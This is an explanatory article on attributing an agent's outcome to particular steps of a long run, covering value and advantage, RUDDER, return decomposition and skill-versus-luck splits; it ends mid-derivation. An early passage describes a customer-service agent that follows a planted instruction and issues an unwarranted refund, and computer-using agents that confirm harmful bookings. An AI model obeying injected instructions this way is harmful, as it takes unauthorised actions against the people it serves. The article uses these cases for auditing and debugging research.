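# Attributing an Agent's Final Outcome to Specific Steps in a Long Run

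## What is being asked when an outcome is credited to one step?

Step attribution is the attempt to identify which steps of an agent's long run were responsible for how it ended. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts until it finishes its task, such as winning a game or fixing a bug, or runs out of time. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the problem is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it back to 1961. Researchers who study agents built on large language models more often call it failure attribution, because they usually start from a run that went wrong. In a separate literature, researchers explain agents that have finished training and pick out moments of a run for a person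 to look at.

People who train agents need attributions to know which actions to make more likely, and people who debug agents need them to know what to repair. Finding the responsible step by hand is slow. When three experts marked it in 184 failures for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), they spent between 23 and 31 hours each. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also lists auditing as a use, for runs in which one early decision may sit among hundreds of harmless steps.

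People who investigate misbehaviour already know what the harmful act was, but not at which step the agent decided on it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, makes the payment and then sends the customer a courteous reply. The money leaves at the third step, but the agent made the decision at the second. *SEAM* (2026) returned computer-using agents to the review page of a harmful booking, where the next click commits it, and asked some of them whether to submit or stop. Asking lowered harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points. It changed almost nothing when the agent had read the fact that warned against the booking several steps earlier, in an email, so an investigator who looked only at the final click would miss part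 of what led to the booking.

### Return, value and advantage

A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did from start to finish. A step is one unit of that record, such as a move in a game, a message, or a tool call with its result. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen. The policy is usually partly random, so the same agent can produce different runs of the same task.

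The outcome is whatever final result needs explaining. In reinforcement learning it is often the return, the sum of the rewards $r$ that the agent collects from step $t$ to the last step $T$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, lets a designer make distant rewards count for less. In many tasks, the only reward is a 1 for success at the end. With $\gamma = 1$, the return in these tasks is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

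A return describes one run. To say anything about a step, researchers compare averages over the many ways a run might have continued:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation the agent faces, which for a language-model agent is the whole transcript so far, and $a$ is an action. The value $V$ is the average return if the agent continues with its policy. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $V$ is the probability of success. $Q$ is the average return when the next action is fixed to $a$ and the agent then follows its policy. The advantage $A$ is $Q - V$, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average choice at that point. Credit is the general term for the share of the outcome, positive or negative, that a method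 assigns to a step, and advantage is one way to define that share.

### A key, a door and ten steps

Suppose an agent has ten steps to get through a locked door. At step 2 it passes a key and picks it up with probability 0.5. Steps 3 to 8 are wandering and have no effect on the outcome. At step 9 it tries the door. With the key, it turns it the right way with probability 0.9, which wins; without the key it always fails. Steps 1 and 10 do nothing. (Reinforcement-learning researchers use a fuller version, the key-to-door task, to test credit assignment.)

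Before step 2, the value is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. The $Q$ is 0.9 for picking up the key and 0 for leaving it, so the advantages are $+0.45$ and $-0.45$. In a successful run, the value rises from 0.45 to 0.9 at step 2, stays there during the wandering, and rises by 0.10 to 1 at step 9.

The two gains add up to 0.55, which is the outcome, 1, minus the starting value, 0.45. Changes in value along a run always sum to the final outcome minus the starting value, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the same identity in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* for failed coding runs, where the losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success. The credit therefore accounts for how far the outcome departed from the initial expectation, and no step is credited with the starting 0.45.

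### Why one final signal says so little

We know these values because the example states every probability. With a real agent, someone has to estimate them from poor data. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for language models, describes agent runs that last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Each of these runs ends in a single verdict of success or failure.

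Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, takes the final score for one run, subtracts the average score over other runs of the same task, and assigns the difference to every token in the run. In the key-and-door run, the six wandering steps would get as much credit as picking up the key. This error averages out over many runs, because a left turn at step 5 occurs as often in failed runs as in successful ones, so its positive and negative credit cancel. Longer runs require more runs for this to happen. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one.

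Most credit-assignment methods rely to some degree on the shortcut of crediting steps shortly before the end, according to Pignatelli and colleagues. In this example, that would favour turning the key over picking it up seven steps earlier. Credit is also harder to assign when several routes lead to the same success. If there were a second key in the corridor, neither pick-up would be a bottleneck, so each would get less credit. Other methods redistribute the final reward over earlier steps, and try to get around the delay by learning to predict the return from part of a run.

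Steps also depend on one another. The key is worth 0.9 only because of what this agent does with keys later. A clumsier agent might turn the key correctly with probability 0.2. Its starting value would be 0.10, picking up the key would raise that to 0.20, and a correct turn would raise it to 1. The gains are now 0.10 and 0.80, so the ranking of the two steps has flipped. The successful run contains the same actions in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the transcript alone which agent produced it.

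### Four questions about the same step

"Which step was responsible?" can mean several things. Zhang warns against combining predictive value and causal contribution into one unspecified number called credit, and the key-and-door run shows why.

A person may want to know when the outcome became predictable. An observer who knows the agent's habits would put the chance of success at 45% until step 2, 90% after it, and 100% after step 9, so the answer depends on what probability counts as predictable. It also depends on what the observer can see, since somebody who watches only the door learns nothing until step 9. The forecast can also change without any choice by the agent. If the lock had rusted solid at step 5, the estimated chance of success would have dropped to zero while the agent was just wandering.

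Another question is which choice changed the probability of the outcome. Advantage measures this, and in the successful run step 2 has the highest advantage, 0.45 compared with 0.10. Shen and colleagues point out that the change in value and the advantage are equal in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The two can differ when chance affects the result, for example when a lock sometimes rusts.

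Whether a step was necessary is a separate question. The run fails without the key from step 2 or with a wrong turn at step 9, so both steps were necessary, and necessity doesn't rank one above the other. A necessary step also need not have a high advantage. If the agent always picks up the key, the value before step 2 is already 0.9, so the pick-up has an advantage of zero, even though the door still won't open without the key. Pignatelli and colleagues make the converse point that an action can be optimal but contribute nothing because every alternative would have done as well, which is true of all the wandering steps.

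Research on failed language-model runs mostly relies on necessity. Zhang and colleagues write $Z(\tau) = 1$ for a run $\tau$ that fails. They call an error at step $t$ decisive if the run would succeed ($Z = 0$) after replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, keeping everything before it unchanged, and adjusting the later actions "to ensure correctness". The earliest such error is the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, except that the run continues without further adjustment after the correction. This difference determines whether the answer is a fact or a probability. In a run where the agent left the key behind at step 2, correcting that step guarantees a win if the later actions must also be right. If the agent chooses its own later actions, it wins nine times in ten.

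Last, somebody may want to know when it became too late to change the outcome. To find this point of commitment, Shah resamples one step at a time from the same policy, lets the run continue, and takes the latest step at which resampling still measurably shifts the outcome. It has to be the latest because restarting from an idle step such as step 5 also resamples the turn of the key at step 9, which makes the idle step seem to have an effect. In the successful run, the point of commitment is step 9.

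Set side by side, for the three ways the run can go:

| | Success (45% of runs) | Failure, no key (50%) | Failure, wrong turn (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictable with 90% confidence | after step 2 | after step 2 | after step 9 |
| Choice that most raised the probability of this outcome | step 2 | step 2 | step 9 |
| Necessary for this outcome | steps 2 and 9 | step 2 | step 9 |
| Last step at which deciding again could change it | step 9 | step 2 | step 9 |

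The measures give different answers for the successful run but the same answer for each of the two failures, because a failure in the toy example has one cause, which takes effect at once. In real failures, their answers differ. Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent, whose runs averaged 61 steps, from many points in 47 failed runs and estimated its chance of success at each. They located the largest drop in that chance and, separately, the point of no return, after which they could certify that the chance stayed below 15%. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the largest drop. They call the largest drop the "decisive step", but Zhang and colleagues use that name differently. The term is best kept for the earliest correction that would have rescued the run.

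Another candidate is the step where trouble first becomes visible, but this is misleading. An agent that left the key behind shows no sign of trouble until it reaches the door at step 9 without the key, seven steps after the run was lost.

"Too late" can mean too late for the agent's own decisions to change the outcome, or too late for outside help to change it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes identifying the moment when failure became inevitable a standard part of diagnosing an agent, but that moment depends on which meaning is used. Giving the keyless agent a key at step 8 would usually rescue the run, even though its own decisions had stopped mattering six steps earlier. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measures how late outside help can arrive by giving agents missing information at different points in a run. It found a cut-off only for information about the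 goal or constraints that was critical to the outcome, which had to arrive within about the first 30% of the run.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same web task, without using probabilities, to find the last state they share, the bifurcation point. For most of the agents it covers, the first wrong step was usually opening the wrong item's page. In the corridor example, the method would put the bifurcation point at step 2 if the agent failed because it had no key. If the agent failed because of a wrong turn, the point would be at step 9, provided the wandering leads back to the same spot. The method needs a successful run for comparison, and a hard task may not have one.

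### What the agent's strategy was

All of this concerns one run, or one task run many times. Readers of an attribution often want to know instead what strategy the agent was following and what it will do next time. A strategy here is a regularity in the agent's policy that holds across situations and predicts its choices in unseen runs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Step scores explain sequences and actions, so they do not explain a strategy, which belongs to the policy.

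Suppose three agents behave identically in the corridor. The first picks up keys half the time, wherever it finds them. The second picks up anything shiny half the time. The third picks up whatever is in its path at step 2 half the time and ignores everything after that. All three have the same value at every step, so any correct method will credit the pick-up with 0.45 in each case. But if the key were moved to step 4, the third agent would walk past it. If a brass button were left on the floor, the second agent could pick it up anywhere, the third could do so only at step 2, and the first would leave it there.

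A local correlate is a step or feature that correlates with the outcome in the observed runs but does not predict what the agent would do elsewhere. Some local correlates have no influence on the outcome. If the agent glances at its hand at step 5 whenever it holds a key, 90% of the runs with a glance succeed and none of the others do, but making a keyless agent look at its hand would not open the door. A real cause can also be a local correlate. If the agent grabs whatever it finds at step 2, picking up the key caused the success, but someone who concluded that the agent seeks out keys would be wrong about what it would do in the next building.

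Looking for high scores can also miss a strategy that the agent clearly has. If an agent always picks up a key, the advantage of picking it up is zero, because advantage compares an action with the agent's own average. Distinguishing a strategy from a local correlate requires testing the agent in situations that the original runs did not contain.

A physics puzzle in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) shows that the object responsible for success can depend on the layout. The same catapult level comes in different layouts, and researchers can freeze an attempt midway, change one object and let it continue. In a layout solved by bouncing a ball off a deflector, removing the deflector makes the attempt fail, but shrinking the ball that sets things in motion does not. In a layout solved by launching directly, the reverse is true. Each result is a sound causal finding about its own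 run, but applying it to the other layout would identify the wrong object as critical.

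## How does return decomposition spread a final reward over earlier steps?

Return decomposition replaces the single reward at the end of a run with smaller rewards that arrive at earlier steps and add up to the same return. An agent that learns from these rewards gets feedback soon after it acts. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method, also called RUDDER, to speed up training. The smaller rewards are also attributions, because each one is a step's share of the outcome.

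### Why late rewards slow learning down

Temporal-difference learning is one of the two main ways reinforcement-learning agents estimate the value of their actions. The agent moves its estimate for each step towards the reward it just received plus its own estimate for the next step. In the key-and-door run, where the agent may pick up a key at step 2 and needs it at step 9, the first win raises the estimate only for the steps at the door. Later wins raise the estimates for earlier steps, one step at a time back to step 2, and each update passes back only part of the correction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay.

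In Monte Carlo learning, the agent uses the complete return of each run, so a win changes the estimate for step 2 immediately. But that return also reflects everything else that happened in the run, and the agent needs many runs to average out this noise. The number of estimates the noise can affect grows exponentially with the delay of the reward.

### RUDDER step by step

RUDDER starts from the idea that a designer can move rewards between steps without changing what the agent should do. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The best policy in one is then also the best in the other. Moving reward from the end of a run to earlier steps produces a return-equivalent process as long as each run's total reward stays the same.

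Among all such redistributions, Arjona-Medina and colleagues look for one in which the expected future reward is zero after every step. Whatever an action contributes then arrives at once, and the agent can judge the action by averaging its immediate reward. They prove that this happens exactly when the credit $c_t$ for each step after the first equals, on average, the change in $Q$ since the step before:

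$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The agent doesn't know $Q$, so RUDDER trains a network to predict the final return from each prefix of the run, meaning everything up to step $t$. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. If $\hat{R}_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, and $\hat{R}_0$ is zero, the credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

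$$c_t = \hat{R}_t - \hat{R}_{t-1}$$

As with changes in value, the intermediate predictions cancel when the credits are added up, which leaves only the last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = \hat{R}_T - \hat{R}_0 = \hat{R}_T$$

If the last prediction misses the true return, RUDDER pays the difference as an extra reward after the final step, so that the total stays right. A network that had learned the key-and-door probabilities perfectly would give these credits:

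| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3–8 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure, no key | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, wrong turn | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |

From step 2 onwards, these credits are the changes in value along the run. Step 1 does nothing, yet in a successful run it gets as much credit as picking up the key. Its 0.45 is the agent's chance of success before it has done anything, which must be assigned to some step for the credits to add up to 1. This doesn't affect learning, because every run gets the same 0.45, but a reader of the top row who didn't know the convention would think that the first step mattered.

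The network also has to detect the key when the agent picks it up. If later observations show that the agent is holding a key, the network can predict the return accurately at the end without having detected the pick-up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They address it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive situations, so that an event appears in the input mainly when it happens. For Atari games, they also penalise late predictions, which trains the network to store important events as early as possible. Which steps get credit therefore depends partly on how the designers built and trained the predictor.

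The network's predictions also depend on which runs it is trained on. In the Atari experiments, it learned from a buffer of at most 128 run segments, which favoured segments with large prediction errors or unusual returns. This is a sensible way to find rare rewards, but the resulting predictions may not match the current agent's real chances, unlike those in the table above.

### What RUDDER achieved

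Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of older methods. In the Trace-Back task, an agent moves around a grid for 20 steps, and only its first two moves matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points at once but earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 at once and nothing later. In a 6-step version, RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes to solve the task, and Q(λ), a temporal-difference method, needed about 14,700. With 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 and Q(λ) about 187,000. In the other two tasks, an agent had to defuse a bomb before running away, or pick the better half of a branching tree. RUDDER solved all three tasks significantly faster than every method they compared it with.

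The results on 52 Atari games were less clear-cut. The baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard training method, and each agent trained on 200 million frames. Adding RUDDER sped up learning in 32 games and slowed it in 20. It gave higher scores at the end of training in 29 games and the baseline was ahead in 23. Some of the final scores, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Game | Baseline | With RUDDER |
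|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

The researchers had singled out the first four games for their delayed rewards. Skiing's penalties also come only at the end, but RUDDER made no difference there. The researchers blamed most of the failures on the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk. They also split the games into chunks of about 500 frames before redistributing rewards, so credit could not move further back than that.

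RUDDER's credits were checked as attributions only by visual inspection. In Bowling, RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, it rewarded entering a room with treasure, then gave more reward as the player got closer to the treasure. Both look reasonable, but nobody tested whether changing those actions would lower the score by the credited amount.

### Fitting rewards to the total

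A more direct approach is to search for a reward function whose values add up to the return in every recorded run. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write the least-squares version of this objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{r}(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

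where $R(\tau)$ is the return of run $\tau$ and $\hat{r}$ is the per-step reward to be learned. The method assumes that the return really is a sum of hidden per-step rewards, as when a robot's score is the distance it runs. They call the problem "ill-posed", because there are far fewer totals than steps. Some solutions fit all the totals and give a learning agent almost no guidance.

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid choosing between steps altogether. Their method, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), gives every step in a run the same share of the return and then averages over all the runs that contain the step:

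$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau) \mid (s,a) \in \tau\right]$$

The IRCR paper calls this credit "non-committal" and suitable when nothing is known about the task. It needs no extra network. If we divide by the ten steps of the key-and-door run, picking up the key gets 0.09, because 90% of the runs that contain it succeed. Each wandering step taken with the key in hand also gets 0.09, for the same reason. The shares don't have to add up to the outcome; in a run that fails because of a wrong turn, they total about 0.68, although the return is zero. IRCR measures how well the runs that pass through a step turn out, which is useful for steering an agent towards good regions but can't distinguish the pick-up from the six steps after it.

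Randomized return decomposition, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, lies between the two. It asks the reward function to predict the return from a random subset $I$ of $K$ steps, scaled up to the length of the run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{K} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(R(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat{r}(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

They prove that this equals the least-squares objective plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within a run. With $K = T$ the penalty disappears, and with $K = 1$ the best solution is uniform credit. On simulated walking and running robots, in tasks of up to 1,000 steps, the method with $K = 64$ generally learned faster and ended with better policies than IRCR or RUDDER. It also beat a version without the penalty in most tasks. A preference for even credit therefore helped the robots learn, but that is little evidence of whether the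 steps mattered equally.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, cut each run in two at a random point and train a network $f$ so that its scores for the two parts add up to the return:

$$f(\text{first part}) + f(\text{second part}) \approx R(\tau)$$

A step's credit is the score of the prefix that ends with it minus the score of the prefix that ends just before it. A second network averages these differences over the histories that lead to the same situation. On seven robot tasks, the method beat RUDDER every time. It learned faster than IRCR and randomized return decomposition on most of the tasks and was slightly behind both on one. One to five cuts worked best. The method did badly with no cuts, where the network only learned to predict totals, and with a cut at every step, where it had to find per-step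 rewards directly.

The robot tasks suit these methods unusually well because their returns are sums of per-step rewards by construction. The researchers took environments with known per-step rewards, hid those rewards, and gave the agent only their sum. This also let them compare the learned rewards with the hidden ones. Lin and colleagues plotted their learned rewards against the robots' movement in four tasks and found that the learned rewards rose with forward motion, as the hidden rewards do. This check is rarely possible elsewhere. A coding agent that passes or fails its tests, for example, has no hidden per-step rewards to compare with.

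### Sending credit back through memory

Some methods skip the steps in between and send credit straight to an event that the agent remembers. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, gave an agent an external memory with one entry per step. When the agent reads strongly from this memory at a later step $t'$, their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, adds part of the value predicted there to the rewards of the remembered steps:

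$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}(t)\, \hat{V}_{t'+1}$$

Here $w_{t'}(t)$ is the share of attention that the agent gives to step $t$ when it reads its memory, and $\alpha$ scales the transfer. The algorithm skips very recent steps, which ordinary learning can handle.

In the full key-to-door task, the agent spends the time between the key and the door collecting apples for points. Only the agent with Temporal Value Transport learned to pick up the key reliably. Agents without it could also learn the task when the apple rewards varied little, so variation in these unrelated rewards was a large part of the difficulty. The agent recalls the key to predict how many points it will get, not to decide how to act at the door, since walking up to the door is right whether or not it has the key. Credit therefore goes to whatever memory helps with the prediction, which in this task was the memory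 of picking up the key.

A memory that the agent looks up for some other reason gets credit too. Hung and colleagues warn that such transfers can bias an agent on tasks that don't need long-range credit, and their own agent did slightly worse on one of these tasks. The transported value also adds to the run's total reward, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that this may change the optimal policy.

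Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, learn the links between earlier situations and later rewards by regression. Their network predicts each reward from the current situation and a sum of contributions from all earlier ones, by minimising

$$\left(r_t - g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) - b(s_t)\right)^2$$

The term $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward predicted from the current situation alone. The gate $g(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier situations count toward this reward, and $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of one earlier situation. Once the network has learned $c$, the agent receives $c(s_t)$ as a bonus on reaching a situation, long before the real reward arrives. In a grid version of key-to-door, with 60 steps of apple collecting between the key and the door, this "synthetic return" jumped when the agent picked up the key and stayed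 near zero afterwards. The agent learned to open the door with the bonus but not without it.

The method also solved Skiing, the Atari game where RUDDER had made no difference, though with much more training. It reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous record holder, Agent57. These results come from the best 4 of 40 training runs, and the others varied widely.

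### Retrieval-weighted credit in 2026

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) uses retrieval to weight credit for a language-model agent. It also compares a simpler version, without retrieval, to RUDDER on a small watch-repair task adapted from an example in the RUDDER paper. The agent sees a watch's brand, decides at the first step whether to repair it, and learns 50 steps later what it earned. The simpler version tests which parts of the situation change more often under one action than the other, marks the points where the agent controls something, and records the average return of each choice there. Over 20 training runs each, the simpler version took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, and RUDDER took 3,327. In all 20 of its runs, the simpler version correctly identified that the agent controlled only whether the watch had been repaired.

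That is a clear success on a task with a single decision and five neatly separated variables. The test finds what the agent controls, which does not always affect the outcome. If the agent could also switch a lamp on and off, it would get a marker for the lamp, and only the recorded averages would show that the lamp made no difference.

Language-model agents have no such list of variables, so the retrieval-weighted version uses a rule of thumb. It marks every tool call that changes the environment, compares the words in each marked call's output with those in the final observation, and gives more weight to the most similar calls. The weights multiply the advantage that LOOP, a training method that compares each run with other runs of the same task, assigns to the whole run. Selvakumar trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. At the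 last training step, the agent succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts, compared with 35.4% for plain LOOP.

Each method had one training run with 48 attempts per training step, so the result is 22 successes against 17. The mix of tasks also seems to have differed. The retrieval-weighted agent solved half of the easy tasks, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which gives 45.8% only if about 8% of its tasks were hard. For plain LOOP, about 17% were hard. Selvakumar presents this comparison, which didn't include RUDDER, as a demonstration rather than a confirmed effect. Even if the gain is real, similar wording is weak evidence that a call caused the outcome. If an agent deletes the wrong file early and then sends three routine messages, the final screen may look much more like the messages than the deletion.

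### Many divisions, one total

Every method that divides up the return has to choose among many divisions with the same total. In the key-and-door run, a method could assign $k$ to picking up the key, $1-k$ to turning it the right way, $-k$ to turning it the wrong way, and zero to everything else, where $k$ is any number. A successful run then totals $k + (1-k) = 1$, a run with a wrong turn totals $k - k = 0$, and a run without the key totals 0. The least-squares objective is zero for every $k$, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose one.

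The door gets all the credit when $k = 0$, and the key gets all of it when $k = 1$. With $k = -3$, picking up the key gets $-3$, the right turn gets $+4$ and the wrong turn gets $+3$. Every run keeps its total, so every policy keeps its expected return. The optimal policy is therefore still to pick up the key and turn it the right way, even though a credit of $-3$ makes picking up the key look like a serious mistake.

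Splitting the run into two parts doesn't determine how to divide the reward either. A first part that ends with the agent holding the key can have any score, as long as the two parts' scores add up to the final reward.

RUDDER's requirement that expected future credit be zero determines a single value of $k$. After the pick-up, the credit still to come is $1-k$ with probability 0.9 and $-k$ with probability 0.1, which averages $0.9 - k$. This is zero only when $k = 0.9$. (The table of RUDDER's credits shows 0.45 for the key because the other 0.45 went to step 1.) For the clumsier agent, which turns the key correctly only 20% of the time, the same requirement gives $k = 0.2$. The choice is principled, but it depends on the added requirement and on how often the agent turns the key correctly.

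For the guarantee about the optimal policy, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't discount later rewards. With $k = -3$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the $+4$ at the door, seven steps later, is worth only about 1.9 when the agent reaches the key. That doesn't make up for the $-3$, so the agent would learn to leave the key where it is. In practice, agents usually discount later rewards, which is one reason two redistributions with the same totals can train very different agents.

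Regression on memories has a similar problem. Raposo and colleagues state that when several earlier situations predict the same reward, their method does not determine which one gets the credit. If the agent glances at its hand at step 5 whenever it holds a key, the glance predicts success just as accurately as picking up the key does. The network would make the same predictions whether it credited one of them or split the credit between them.

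### Credit for becoming predictable

Even the one division that RUDDER selects, computed from perfect predictions, does not measure only what the agent's choices contributed. The change in $Q$ from one step to the next has two parts:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \left[V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\right]$$

The first part is the advantage of the action at step $t$. The second is the change in expected return after the previous action and before the agent chooses the next one. If the environment is deterministic and the network's input includes everything relevant, the second part is zero. Otherwise it reflects chance outcomes in the environment, information new to the network, or both.

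Suppose the lock rusts solid while the agent is wandering with the key, an event so rare that the other probabilities hardly change. The agent sees the rust when it arrives at step 6, and then turns left. The predicted return drops from 0.9 to 0, so the left turn gets a credit of $-0.9$, and a right turn would have got the same.

The error does no harm in training because an agent learns by comparing the actions available in one situation, and the rust lowers the credit of all of them equally. More generally, Lin and colleagues prove that adding to the action values any amount that depends only on the situation leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But a person who reads the transcript of one run sees $-0.9$ next to "turned left" and can't tell that turning right would have scored the same.

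Credit moves in the same way when information reaches the network late. If the key first appears in the network's input at step 5, when the agent glances at its hand, the prediction rises at step 5 and the glance gets the 0.45 that belonged to the pick-up. RUDDER's Bowling example is similar. It gives credit to the actions that steer the ball, but also to the moment the pins fall, when the score becomes certain and the player has nothing left to do. Hindsight and counterfactual methods are meant to remove this kind of luck from the credit.

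## How can credit separate the agent's choices from luck?

Two people choose lottery numbers, and one wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but the loser's was just as good because every set of numbers had the same expected payoff. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use this example to introduce a way to split a return exactly into the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of luck. They treat randomness in the environment as an imaginary second player, nature, who moves after each of the agent's actions.

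### Skill and luck in one run

The agent's actions already have a score, the advantage $A$. Nature's moves get a score in the same way. It is the value of the situation that followed, minus the average value of the situations that could have followed the same action:

$$B_t = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s') \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

The advantage contains the expected next value, since $A_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s') \mid s_t,a_t] - V^\pi(s_t)$. Adding $\gamma B_t$ replaces that expected value with the one that actually came about:

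$$A_t + \gamma B_t = r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

When we add these terms up over a run, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$G_1 = V^\pi(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left(A_t + \gamma B_t\right)$$

The return is the starting value, plus the agent's advantages (skill), plus nature's (luck). If the environment is deterministic, every $B_t$ is zero.

In the key-and-door run, all the chance came from the agent, which picked up the key half the time and turned it the right way nine times in ten. Suppose instead that the agent always turns the key the right way, but the lock sticks in one try out of ten. The values along the run stay the same, but the split changes:

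| | Starting value | Step 2, skill | Step 9, skill | Step 9, luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, agent could have turned it wrong | 0.45 | +0.45 | +0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Success, lock could have stuck | 0.45 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.10 | 1 |
| Failure, agent turned it wrong | 0.45 | +0.45 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, lock stuck | 0.45 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |

A method that credits each step with the change in value gives the same credit in the first and second rows. It also gives the same credit in the third and fourth, although an engineer would want to retrain the agent in the third and oil the lock in the fourth.

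"Skill" has a narrow meaning here. An agent that always turns the key the right way gets no skill credit at the door, while an agent that is equally likely to take or leave the key gets 0.45 when it makes the better choice.

Luck also depends on how the situation is defined. If the lock had rusted a year before the run, its state wouldn't be random, but the expected return of an agent that couldn't know this would still fall from 0.9 to 0 at the door. A language-model agent's situation is its transcript, so $B$ includes every surprising tool result, even one that reports a fact that was true all along.

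To estimate the three parts, Pan and Schölkopf search for functions $V$, $A$ and $B$ that add up to the return in every recorded run. They require $A$ to average zero over the policy's actions and $B$ to average zero over the situations that can follow an action. These constraints rule out the other solutions that return decomposition allowed. In the original key-and-door run, the credits must be $+0.10$ and $-0.90$ for the two turns, and $\pm 0.45$ for taking and leaving the key. The solution is unique if the recorded runs, which may come from a different agent, cover every possible transition. In practice, few agents know how likely each next situation is, so the researchers train another network that sorts transitions into a small number of types. If that network is wrong about what could have happened, the estimated luck will be wrong too.

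### Reasoning back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work backwards. They ask how likely it is that the agent took a particular action, given what happened later. Let $h(a \mid s,y)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that it later reached situation $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a \mid s,y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s,a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

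If the action does not affect the chance of reaching $y$, knowing that the agent reached $y$ does not help predict which action it took, so the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means the action made $y$ more likely.

The usual definition of $Q$ averages future rewards over runs that begin with $a$, which means weighting each later situation by $P(y \mid s,a)$. Bayes' rule lets us write that weight as $P(y \mid s)$ times the ratio. The average can then run over everything the agent does from $s$, whichever action it took. Subtracting the value gives the advantage:

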